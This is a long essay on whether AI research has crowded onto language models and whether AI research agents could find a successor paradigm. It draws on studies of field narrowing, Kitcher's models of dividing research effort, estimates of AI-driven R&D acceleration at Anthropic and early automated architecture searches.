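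The other version assumes that nobody knows who is ahead. Researchers spend a fixed share of their turns innovating. In the rest, they each compare their knowledge with that of someone chosen at random, and copy that person's knowledge if it is more advanced. Adding researchers then cannot raise the speed beyond a limit, which depends on the share of turns spent innovating. By Nunn and colleagues' formula, the limit is highest when that share is about 72%, at about 1.44 rungs per unit of time. A single researcher who only innovated would climb one rung per unit of time, so even an infinitely large community would be at most 44% faster.

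Real fields lie between these extremes. Nunn and colleagues prove that no way of dividing time between learning and innovating can beat the first version, and that a community can always match the second. AI laboratories were closer to the first version when they published most of their methods. Now they keep more methods secret, so a newcomer is less likely to know which ideas are the most advanced, and the field may gain less from each additional researcher.

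In both versions, growth speeds the community up or, at worst, barely changes its speed. The model therefore supports the claim that larger fields produce fewer new ideas per researcher, but not the claim that they produce fewer in total. It can't show whether large fields fail to recognize new ideas, because everyone who hears of a better idea adopts it at once. And because the model has only one ladder, researchers never have to choose between improving the current approach and starting on a different one, so they cannot all crowd into the same direction.

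## Has AI research herded onto one approach, and does that delay a successor?

Some prominent AI researchers think far too many of their peers have chosen to improve language models instead of trying something else. They are describing herding, in which people choose a direction because others have chosen it or because it brings rewards.

### Who makes the complaint

Sutskever has argued that AI research herded onto one approach, remarking that the field has more companies than ideas. He told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that from roughly 2020 to 2025 everyone did the same thing because companies had seen how reliably scaling worked. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has sought money at a valuation of $32 billion, so he benefits if investors think the large laboratories are stuck.

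François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library and the ARC visual puzzles, went further on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, saying that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He said it had stopped publishing the details of its best models, which led other laboratories to do the same, and had set off enthusiasm for language models that drew resources away from everything else. Chollet recalled that progress was faster in 2015 and 2016, when a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, because they explored more directions.

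Chollet was then an engineer at Google, one of OpenAI's main rivals. In the same interview he launched a prize fund of over $1 million for solving ARC, which he had designed to require new ideas. He later left Google to start his own AI company, according to *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*. Chollet's claim was still circulating in October 2026, when TechRadar made it a quote of the day.

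Chollet's numbers look too high. Submissions to NeurIPS rose less than sevenfold between 2017 and 2025, far short of a thousandfold. A delay of five to ten years is also hard to explain. He says laboratories were still publishing openly in 2020, so even if all work on alternatives had stopped that year, the field would have lost only about four years by the time he spoke. The delay could be longer only if the crowding continued for years afterwards or the field had lost skills it could not quickly replace.

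Chollet also said that existing technology had reached a plateau on ARC. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% on a version of the test, above the prize's 85% target, though it used far more computing power than the prize rules allowed. Chollet could fairly call the method behind o3 a new idea, but it came from OpenAI, which he had blamed for the shortage of new ideas.

### Measuring the crowd

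Lu and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt to measure herding in AI. They collected 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025 from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. They took the ten most distinctive words from each abstract, meaning words frequent in that abstract but rare in others. They then calculated how unevenly each year's papers were spread over these keywords.

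Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists usually apply to incomes. It is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a single keyword accounts for almost everything. The coefficient stayed at about 0.26 until 2017 and then rose to 0.33 within eight years. In a field with one popular topic and nine others that share the remaining papers equally, 0.26 would mean that the popular topic has 36% of the papers, and 0.33 would mean that it has 43%. Over the same eight years, AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to more than 55%.

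Researchers also moved into AI from other parts of computer science. Lu and colleagues divided the discipline into AI, systems and theory, and assigned each author every year to the field where they had published most. They found 918,862 switches between fields, 53.8% of them into AI. The chance of switching into AI was highest for fairly productive researchers about 32 years after their first publication. Someone who first published at 25 would be 57 by then, although Lu and colleagues describe this group as mid-career.

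Reviewers' average confidence in their judgements also fell between 2017 and 2025, from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale, in a set of 73,089 reviews from 45 conferences. Unsure reviewers may prefer papers that resemble familiar work, which would make an unusual architecture harder to publish. But the data cover nearly all of these conferences only from 2023 or later, so the changing mix of conferences could explain some of the fall.

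Lu and colleagues tracked the supply of ideas by counting nouns. They treated a noun as an idea in a given year if at least ten papers used it that year and at least ten used it the next. An idea was new when it first qualified and dead after three years in a row without qualifying. The share of ideas that were new jumped around 2012, the year of AlexNet, and again around 2017, the year of the Transformer, and declined after each jump.

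The number of living ideas rose along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling. Lu and colleagues call this ceiling a carrying capacity, after the largest population that an environment can support. Each breakthrough raised the ceiling, but the number of ideas later dropped below it. The drop was modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer, and another seems to have begun since large language models became dominant.

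They found similar waves in structural biology, which studies the shapes of molecules such as proteins. New ideas surged as cryo-electron microscopy, a method of imaging frozen molecules, became precise enough to show nearly every atom. New ideas were already declining by late 2015, when the field formally celebrated the method. A smaller surge began in 2018 with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Universities had led the work on microscopy, so corporate money can't be the only cause of these waves.

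Lu and colleagues conclude that a very successful approach eliminates its rivals and the variety of ideas that its successor would have combined. In Weitzman's terms, the field would be losing ideas to combine, as well as leaving combinations untested.

### Problems with the evidence

Counting new nouns is a crude way to measure new ideas. The Transformer might not have counted as one, because computer scientists already used the word "attention" and "transformer" was already the name of an electrical device. Lu and colleagues got similar results when they counted phrases instead of single nouns, which makes the finding somewhat more credible, but a new phrase can still be a new name for an old method.

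The most recent decline may be partly due to incomplete data. A noun counts for 2024 only if ten papers in the catalogue used it in 2025, and the December 2025 edition that Lu and colleagues used probably did not yet list all of that year's papers. Missing papers reduce births and increase deaths, so they would produce a decline even if researchers were having as many ideas as before. Lu and colleagues could not count 2025 itself, because that requires papers from 2026, and they accept that the years since 2022 are too few for a firm conclusion.

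The claim that each cycle ends more sharply than the last is based on very few cycles. The curve fitted to each one has six adjustable numbers. The AlexNet cycle, from 2012 to 2017, has only six yearly counts, so the curve could match almost any pattern in them.

The share of switches that ended in AI, 53.8%, is less dramatic than it sounds. With only three fields, up to half of all switches could end in AI even if as many people left it as joined it. At most 46.2% of switches started in AI, so arrivals outnumbered departures by at least 70,000 over 36 years, in a group of 3.7 million authors. The surplus would be larger if many switches were between systems and theory.

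More importantly for a successor, researchers who join AI don't necessarily join the work on language models. The study's AI category includes evolutionary algorithms, Bayesian statistics and several unusual kinds of neural network, so a database researcher who starts work on a new learning method counts as part of the crowd. The Gini coefficient has the same limitation, because it covers all of computer science. It would rise if AI grew at the expense of operating systems and databases, even if AI researchers were trying as many architectures as before.

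The timing also makes the rise hard to attribute to the Transformer. The coefficient started to rise in 2017, when hardly anyone had yet built on the Transformer. Lu and colleagues smoothed their curves over three years, which can make a rise appear about a year early, but the general growth of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) fits the date at least as well.

The Transformer is a counterexample to the strongest version of their argument. Machine learning had largely converged on deep learning by 2017, yet mainstream deep-learning researchers introduced the new architecture that year, only five years after AlexNet. One of its ingredients, residual connections, came out of the deep-learning boom. So a field that has converged on one approach can still find a new architecture. But the Transformer kept the existing way of learning, so we can't infer that such a field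 would find a new way of learning as easily.

### Other measures of narrowing

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked at AI alone. They used a statistical model to sort AI papers into 557 topics, and measured diversity by how evenly the papers were spread over the topics and how different the topics were from each other. By most of their measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012, in the first years of the deep-learning boom, even as the field's methods converged. It stopped rising from 2017.

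Klinger and colleagues also found that papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than other papers, with more work on deep learning and less on older symbolic methods. This difference was statistically clear in only 5 of the 18 regressions that adjusted for how much each organisation published. Some universities were narrow too, with MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft.

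Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) report the newest measurement in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*. They compared the technical terms in pairs of papers from the same year. The distance between two papers is 0 if they use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they share no terms. In computer science, the average distance fell almost steadily from 2015 to 2025, while it barely changed in mathematics and physics. The total fall was only about 0.016, and two randomly chosen papers still have very little in common.

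| Study | Papers covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Klinger and colleagues | AI, up to 2020 | Diversity rose after 2012 and levelled off from 2017 |
| Lu and colleagues | Computer science, 1990–2025 | Concentration was flat until 2017, then rose |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | Computer science, 2015–2025 | Papers became slightly more alike each year, more slowly after 2022 |

All three studies suggest that AI or computer science has stopped broadening or become somewhat narrower, but they disagree about the timing. Bekkerman and colleagues found that papers kept becoming more alike after 2022, but about 40% more slowly than before. If bigger breakthroughs captured the field more completely, this trend should have sped up once large language models took over.

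The architectures people use provide better evidence of narrowing. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) points out that developers now apply the Transformer's attention to text, image patches and sound. Before 2017, they mostly used LSTMs for text and convolutional networks (which look for local patterns) for images. *From inference to prediction* (2026), a study of scientific papers that use machine learning, found that the use of convolutional networks levelled off and then declined after 2021, as Transformers spread.

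But one architecture can dominate use while many people try to replace it. To estimate when a successor will arrive, we would want to know how many researchers are working on other architectures and learning methods, and how that number has changed, but none of these studies counts them.

### Why researchers crowd together

Herding can result from sensible decisions. Sutskever told Patel that companies love scaling because it is a low-risk way to invest. A company that buys more data and computing power for a known method can be fairly sure of a better model, but if it spends the same money on researchers to find a new idea, it may get nothing.

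Individual researchers face a similar choice. Suppose a researcher can spend two years either improving language models, with an 80% chance of a publishable paper, or trying a new way of learning, with a 2% chance of success. If success would help the researcher's career as much as 20 ordinary papers, the risky project is worth 0.4 papers on average, half as much as the safe project's 0.8. But if everyone else could use the new method, and it were worth 1,000 ordinary papers to the field, the risky project would be worth 20 papers to the field on average. Most researchers would sensibly choose the safe project, although the field would gain far more from the risky one.

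Klinger and colleagues review several versions of this problem that economists have described. In a 2011 model by Daron Acemoglu, researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology even when everyone would benefit if some of them kept working on an alternative. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016) show that competition leads too many people into the areas that seem most rewarding. In a model by Bryan and Lemus (2017), companies race to be first with whatever brings the quickest returns, and neglect research with larger long-term benefits.

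The choice of benchmarks can reinforce this herding. Chollet said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a benchmark becomes popular only after some group makes progress on it, because others can then write papers that improve on the result. He added that the large laboratories had tried ARC, done badly and published nothing. Researchers outside those laboratories therefore couldn't know that the current approach had failed on ARC.

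Peer review may also favour the dominant approach. Several leading conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, of whom five wrote about a third of all papers. Under the strongest version of the rule, those five also had about a third of the weight when reviewers were selected, instead of a twentieth, before any matching by topic. Accepted papers gradually clustered around their tastes. The simulation shows how the rule could narrow a field, but it assumed that reviewers penalise an unfamiliar topic much more heavily than low quality, and real reviewers may behave quite differently.

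Crowding has benefits too. When thousands of people use the same architecture, they share software, find each other's mistakes and improve the method much faster than a few scattered teams could. If the popular approach is the best one available, spreading researchers evenly over every alternative would waste most of their effort.

### How should a field divide its work?

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asks how many scientists should work on an approach that everyone agrees is less promising. In his example, a community of chemists wants to find the structure of a molecule, and X-ray images are more likely to reveal it than guesswork with toy models. Every chemist therefore chooses X-rays, and in the story they still haven't found the structure.

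Kitcher supposes that the chance of success within a given period depends on the number of people, n, who use a method:

chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−k × n))

Here p is the chance that the method would work with unlimited people, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Each added person helps less than the one before. If N people are available, and only one of the methods can work, the best number to assign to the likely method is

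n = (k × N + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / (2 × k)

where p₁ belongs to the likely method and p₂ to the unlikely one. If the formula gives a number larger than N, everyone should use the likely method.

Suppose the likely method has a p of 60%, the unlikely one has a p of 10%, and k is 0.01. The last column of the table also assumes that researchers want credit and that those who used the successful method share the credit equally.

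| Researchers | Best number on the unlikely method | Chance of success with that split | Chance if everyone uses the likely method | Number who choose the unlikely method for credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 38% | 38% | 0 |
| 200 | 10 | 52% | 52% | 0 |
| 400 | 110 | 63% | 59% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 410 | 70% | 60% | 90 |

A field of 100 researchers should put everyone on the likelier method. In a field of 1,000, the last few hundred people would add little to that method, so 410 researchers should work on the other one, even though it is six times less likely to succeed. A field that grows tenfold and keeps everyone on the same approach gains much less than it could.

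Researchers' desire for credit partly corrects the herding. In the field of 1,000, the likely method is so crowded that about 90 people would expect more credit from the unlikely one, and their switching raises the field's chance of success from 60% to 66%. *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a set of lecture slides, attributes to Kitcher the lesson that scientists who seek fame may produce better science than those who seek only the truth. Something similar seems to be happening in AI, since competition from the large laboratories helped persuade Tworek to try a different architecture.

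The numbers in the example are invented, and different assumptions lead to different conclusions. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. In that case, a small field should put everyone on the method more likely to succeed, because dividing the work could leave both methods with too few people. An approach that needs expensive training runs before it shows any advantage might be such a method.

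Critics doubt that scientists' ambitions would produce a good division of labour in practice. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg (project page: *Division of Cognitive Labor*) argue that models like Kitcher's behave quite differently under slightly weaker assumptions. In the example, each researcher knows how many people use each method and how likely it is to work. AI researchers know neither, especially now that the large laboratories keep so much secret. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, argue that deliberately looking for new approaches is not necessarily the best way to search.

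### When news travels too fast

Even people who start out exploring different approaches may soon abandon most of them. The philosopher Zollman (2007) simulated scientists who learn about competing options from their own experiments and from those of colleagues. In some conditions, the community was more likely to reach the right answer when its members knew less about each other's results. But the more reliable communities took longer to agree.

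Suppose a new architecture is better than the old one and wins 60% of small tests against it. A laboratory runs three tests and drops the new architecture if it loses at least two, which happens 35% of the time. If ten laboratories each run their own tests before hearing from the others, the chance that all ten drop it is about 1 in 34,000. If the other nine follow the first laboratory's published result, the chance is 35%. Once everyone has dropped the architecture, nobody runs the further tests that would reveal the mistake.

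In a 2010 paper, Zollman argued that diversity should last long enough that people don't discard theories too quickly, but not so long that they fail to agree. Either limited communication or very strong initial opinions among scientists can preserve diversity. Together, they can keep people divided for too long, according to a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*.

These models make part of Chollet's complaint less certain. He blamed the end of open publication for slowing AI down, but secrecy could also stop one laboratory's early failure from discouraging the others. That helps only if the laboratories are trying different things, because if they are all improving the same architecture, secrecy just makes them repeat each other's work. Other philosophers have since argued that reducing communication is poor general advice, because the benefit appears only in some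 versions of the model.

### Dissenters in a larger field

The number of people working on alternatives to the dominant approach may have grown even if their share of the field has shrunk. NeurIPS submissions rose 6.7-fold between 2017 and 2025. If the number of AI researchers grew as much, the number working on alternatives fell only if their share dropped by more than 85%, for example from 20% of the field to less than 3%.

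The next table shows what this implies for a discovery that would have taken 30 years with the number of people working on alternatives in 2017, assuming the field is 6.7 times as large and then stays that size.

| Share working on alternatives, compared with 2017 | Effort on alternatives, compared with 2017 | Wait if λ = 0.75 | Wait if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6.7 times | 7 years | 14 years |
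| Half | 3.4 times | 12 years | 18 years |
| 15% of the earlier share | about the same | 30 years | 30 years |
| 5% of the earlier share | one third | 68 years | 46 years |

If the share halved, herding would delay the discovery by about five years in either column, but the discovery would still come much sooner than it would have in the smaller field. So herding can make the wait for a successor longer than it would be if today's researchers spread out, without making it longer than it was in 2017.

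The narrowing that Lu and colleagues measured is much too small to cancel so much growth. In the illustration with ten topics, a rise in the Gini coefficient from 0.26 to 0.33 cuts the share of each less popular topic by about 11%. But alternatives to the language model may have lost much more of their share than the average topic did. The field may also have grown less than NeurIPS did. If it grew only as fast as the worldwide count of AI publications, about 9% a year, it doubled in eight years, and alternatives that lost half their share would not have grown at all.

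A small minority can be enough to keep an idea alive. Kitcher gives the example of continental drift, which most geologists of the 1920s and 1930s thought physically impossible. A few, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it. Neural networks also survived for decades with few supporters. Joshua Tenenbaum, an AI researcher quoted by Klinger and colleagues, hoped for the same with his own work, though he thought it "might take another couple decades". So the field may lose little by having few dissenters, as long as they don't all work on the same alternative.

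The success of the dominant approach also helps fund some of its competition. Sutskever, Silver and Tworek all built their reputations at companies that build today's models, and investors might not have trusted them with large sums if those models had failed. That success has also paid for chips that can train other kinds of network, and for coding agents that make unusual architectures easier to write. But it has made chips and researchers more expensive for anyone who wants to replace the dominant approach.

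## Could AI systems that do research find the successor?

A company that wants to pursue an unpopular idea can now use research agents instead of hiring people. These agents are language models that write code, run experiments and read the results. With enough chips, the company can run thousands of copies at once, without risking researchers' careers if the idea fails. Whether this brings a successor sooner depends on how much research the agents can do, and on whether that research includes the kind that leads to new architectures and learning methods.

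### AI's share of the work

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 kinds of work. Claude investigated how people did each kind, and a separate Claude model rated it from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy), with level 4 defined as "led". More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration between people and AI, and none reached level 5.

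The jump from 1% to 26% in six months probably exaggerates the change, because a task counts only once Claude leads it rather than collaborates on it. Many tasks could have been just below that threshold in February. The ratings also come from Anthropic's own model, although the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Because the figure measures tasks rather than discoveries, Claude could lead a quarter of the work without leading any of the search for new architectures.

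A better guide is whether the models are improving faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

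Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. The published findings include that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". This matters more for a successor than the headline figure does.

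Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, progress in methods is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling it with labour alone takes nine times as much labour.

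Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff report that internal models speed them up about 12-fold. The similarity between the two figures is suggestive, but people are poor judges of their own productivity.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI deserves less credit for the acceleration than METR gives it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but a company whose researchers produce ideas faster also has good reason to buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Taking 55% of the 80% that METR credits to AI gives 44%, which is consistent with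 Tadepalli's conclusion that the true share is below half.

Cotra compares the effect to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. That would help more in reaching a discovery than hiring ten times as many people, because it also speeds up the steps that must happen in order, except waiting for experiments to run.

### When would acceleration sustain itself?

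AI labour differs from every earlier input to research because the research improves it. Better methods produce a better model, which does more research, which produces better methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough to keep progress accelerating with no growth in human labour or compute. Their condition is

r × u × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, u is the proportional rise in research effort from one more unit of AI capability, and c is the number of units of capability gained for each proportional rise in algorithmic efficiency. Capability is measured by the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

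They set r at 1. For c, they compare the scores of models trained with different amounts of compute and get 6.5, so tripling the compute adds about seven points. They assume a gain in efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute. The loop then sustains itself if u is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. If Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did, the company would be at the threshold.

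The estimate of u starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold to meet the threshold.

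At 9%, each round of the loop adds less progress than the last. An extra point of capability eventually leads to another 0.56 points, which lead to another 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points including the first. Further progress then depends on more people or more chips. At 15%, each point leads to another full point.

The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in r. The next table repeats the calculation across the values of r that seem plausible for language models.

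| Return to research (r) | Threshold for u | Would 9% be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 22% | No |
| 1 | 15% | No |
| 2 | 8% | Yes, narrowly |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the real gain was twofold, u was about 4%, which is too low in every row. They also point out that people's work is only part of research, so total research effort rises less than people's productivity.

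But u has probably risen since. If the speed-up staff got from AI rose from fourfold in the spring to 12-fold in the autumn, their productivity tripled. At 15% per point, productivity triples in about seven points, so the recent return would be above the threshold if the newest internal models were less than seven points better than those of the spring. The figures may not be comparable, since one comes from a published survey and the other from informal reports. Cunningham and colleagues expected the return to increase and did not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

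Forecasters were more cautious before this year's results. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, experts gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, and forecasters with excellent track records gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. By "successor" he meant the next, better model, which could be another Transformer trained on human text.

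### Cheap checks and expensive ones

AI agents could improve the algorithms behind their successors, in a strong feedback loop, without producing a new paradigm. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that agents need to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into research. They think agents may become very good at making gains that benchmarks can measure but remain worse at major breakthroughs, such as finding a way for models to learn efficiently in new environments.

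Even narrow progress may come in spurts. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts the total compute to 55%. Making it a thousand times more efficient cuts the total to just over 50%, so the later improvements hardly matter until someone improves the other process. Some processes can also only be improved so much. Code that already uses a chip at half its maximum speed can at best become twice as fast.

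Users of these agents have often noticed that the agents' unaided improvements to an algorithm quickly run into diminishing returns. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) formalise this in an "apple-picking" model. If every picker can reach two metres, doubling the number of pickers clears the low branches in half the time, but only taller pickers can get the remaining apples. Similarly, running more copies of today's model may speed up the easy improvements without reaching a new paradigm, which may have to wait for a better model or a person with an unusual idea.

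Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where ideas are cheap to check, and they give architectures as an example of ideas that are expensive to check. An agent that rewrites a piece of code to run faster can time the result within minutes. A new architecture has to be tested in training runs, and it may beat the Transformer at one size but not at another. At $400,000 for a run at a thousandth of full scale, testing 10,000 proposed architectures would cost $4 billion, and the laboratory still couldn't be sure it had kept the right ones. Agents reduce the work of producing ideas and code, so these tests become a larger share of the cost of finding a successor.

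An AI system given a narrow goal could still find a new paradigm without being asked to. As a possible example, Cunningham and colleagues imagine a system that is only trying to raise a benchmark score and comes across an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating its weights while people use it.

### What machines have designed so far

AI systems have already designed architectures, though only small ones. In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025), Liu, Nan and colleagues used language-model agents to propose, program and test variants of linear attention, a substitute for the Transformer's attention that needs less computation. The agents ran 1,773 experiments in about 20,000 hours of chip time, or about 11 hours each. The paper reports 106 designs that beat the best human-made ones in its comparison.

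At $2 to $3 an hour, those experiments would cost about $50,000, which is a small sum for so many attempts. But the models had at most a few hundred million parameters, while the language model of 2020 had 175 billion. The experiments don't show whether the gains would hold at full scale, where other substitutes for attention have had problems. The agents were also searching for improvements to the present paradigm, since they began from a family of designs that people had invented and the models still learned by predicting text.

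A new way of learning would be closer to a successor, and an automated search has found one too, at least for games. A reinforcement learning algorithm contains a rule for adjusting a player's neural network after each experience. People normally write this rule, but in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a second neural network as the rule. Many simulated players learned with it in many different environments, and the system kept adjusting the rule so that they would earn more reward. The resulting rule beat every human-designed one on a standard set of Atari games and did well on other benchmarks not used in the search.

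This is the best evidence that automated search can improve on learning methods designed by people. A game returns a score after every attempt, so the system could compare an enormous number of small changes to the rule. People had chosen the general form of the rule and the environments. Nobody has a similar score for a search for the language model's successor, which would need one that takes little computing power to obtain and still predicts performance in very large models.

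The evidence on whether language models have good research ideas is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si and colleagues in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with people's, but a good rating is much easier to get than a good result. They also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found weaknesses in both taste and execution after four attempts at autonomous research. In tests of AI research skills, the newest models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complicated debugging.

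Models are getting better at choosing the next step in a research project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude did as well or better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Good judgement about ordinary projects should make most research faster, but it may not help much in finding a new paradigm, because the right next step could be one that experienced researchers would reject.

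### Does success in mathematics carry over?

AI's work in mathematics changed Patel's mind about how soon AI could take over AI research. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He argues that current models are unusually persistent and good at connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. He thinks these strengths matter even more in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, while AI companies mostly want a method that works, whether or not anyone can explain it.

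The Transformer fits this argument because its inventors combined ingredients that other researchers had already published. AI has also produced mathematics that experts consider conceptually new. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to many hard problems. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considered the proof's construction completely new.

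So AI can invent something original when it has a well-defined goal, and that ability should carry over to AI research. But the checks available in AI research are less reliable. A computer can check every step of a formal proof and settle for good whether it is correct. A promising result from a small network is only a reason to train a larger one, where the advantage may disappear.

The goal is also less clear than it was for the Unique Games Conjecture, which people had stated precisely long before AI proved it. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that current systems can "ask powerful questions" or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

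His reply works better for a new architecture than for a new way of learning. A company can ask its agents for a network that predicts text equally well with a tenth of the compute, which is a precise enough request. A system that learned from its own experience might predict text badly and still be more capable, so a researcher looking for one would first have to decide what to measure.

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the study of returns in chess software, is more sceptical about the timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. His opponent, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. Both think AI will eventually do this research.

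Other sceptics doubt that the models are as useful as Patel thinks. One reader told him that people who use AI all day at work don't see that usefulness. Patel agreed that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity in most jobs. The same weakness could limit them in the search for a successor. A person who spends three years on an unusual architecture remembers why 40 versions failed, but an agent has to get that from notes because its weights don't change as it works. Good notes may be enough for a week's project, but it's less clear that they are enough for a search that lasts years.

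### Many copies, few searchers

Even very capable agents could make herding worse. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of 41.3 million natural science papers by Hao and colleagues (2026). Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as others and receive 4.84 times as many citations. But the range of topics scientists study shrinks by 4.63% with the adoption of AI, and their engagement with each other's work falls by 22%. AI-assisted research moves towards areas with plenty of data.

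The threefold difference is partly misleading, because scientists who were already productive may be more likely to take up AI. The narrowing is small, and it was among people who use AI as a tool in biology or physics, not agents that choose their own questions in AI research. But it is still worrying for anyone hoping for a successor, because AI-assisted work tends to move away from areas with little data. An unpopular approach resembles those areas, since it has few published results and little shared code.

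Agents may also resemble each other much more than people do. Castellacci and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Song and colleagues, who gave chemistry and physics questions to leading models from four companies. The correlation between the errors of any two models was above 0.8. Song and colleagues attribute this to the companies' similar pretraining text, so buying agents from several suppliers might not add much variety.

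A standard formula in statistics shows how much such a correlation can matter. When N people estimate the same quantity and the errors of each pair have a correlation of ρ (rho), their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent people:

independent equivalents = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

| Correlation (ρ) | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
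| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

With a correlation of 0.8, a million copies are little better than one at judging whether an idea is promising. Copies of a single model might be even more alike. In the earlier example of parallel search, they would correspond to a thousand teams that share a handful of directions.

The formula is too pessimistic about having ideas, though, because a search needs only one searcher to look in the right place and doesn't depend on the average of everyone's opinions. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 copies propose another adjustment to the Transformer and one proposes something different. A laboratory that runs 100,000 copies would get 100 unusual proposals, more than most human research groups could produce. Large numbers can make up for a lack of variety as long as the chance of an unusual proposal isn't zero.

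A laboratory can also raise that chance by telling each copy to develop a different neglected paper, or by forbidding the use of attention and next-token prediction. This would make the proposals more varied, but not necessarily good. The laboratory would still have to choose which ones to test, and if it left that choice to copies of the same model, they would tend to reject the same good idea. Picking some proposals at random, or letting people with different views choose, would protect against this.

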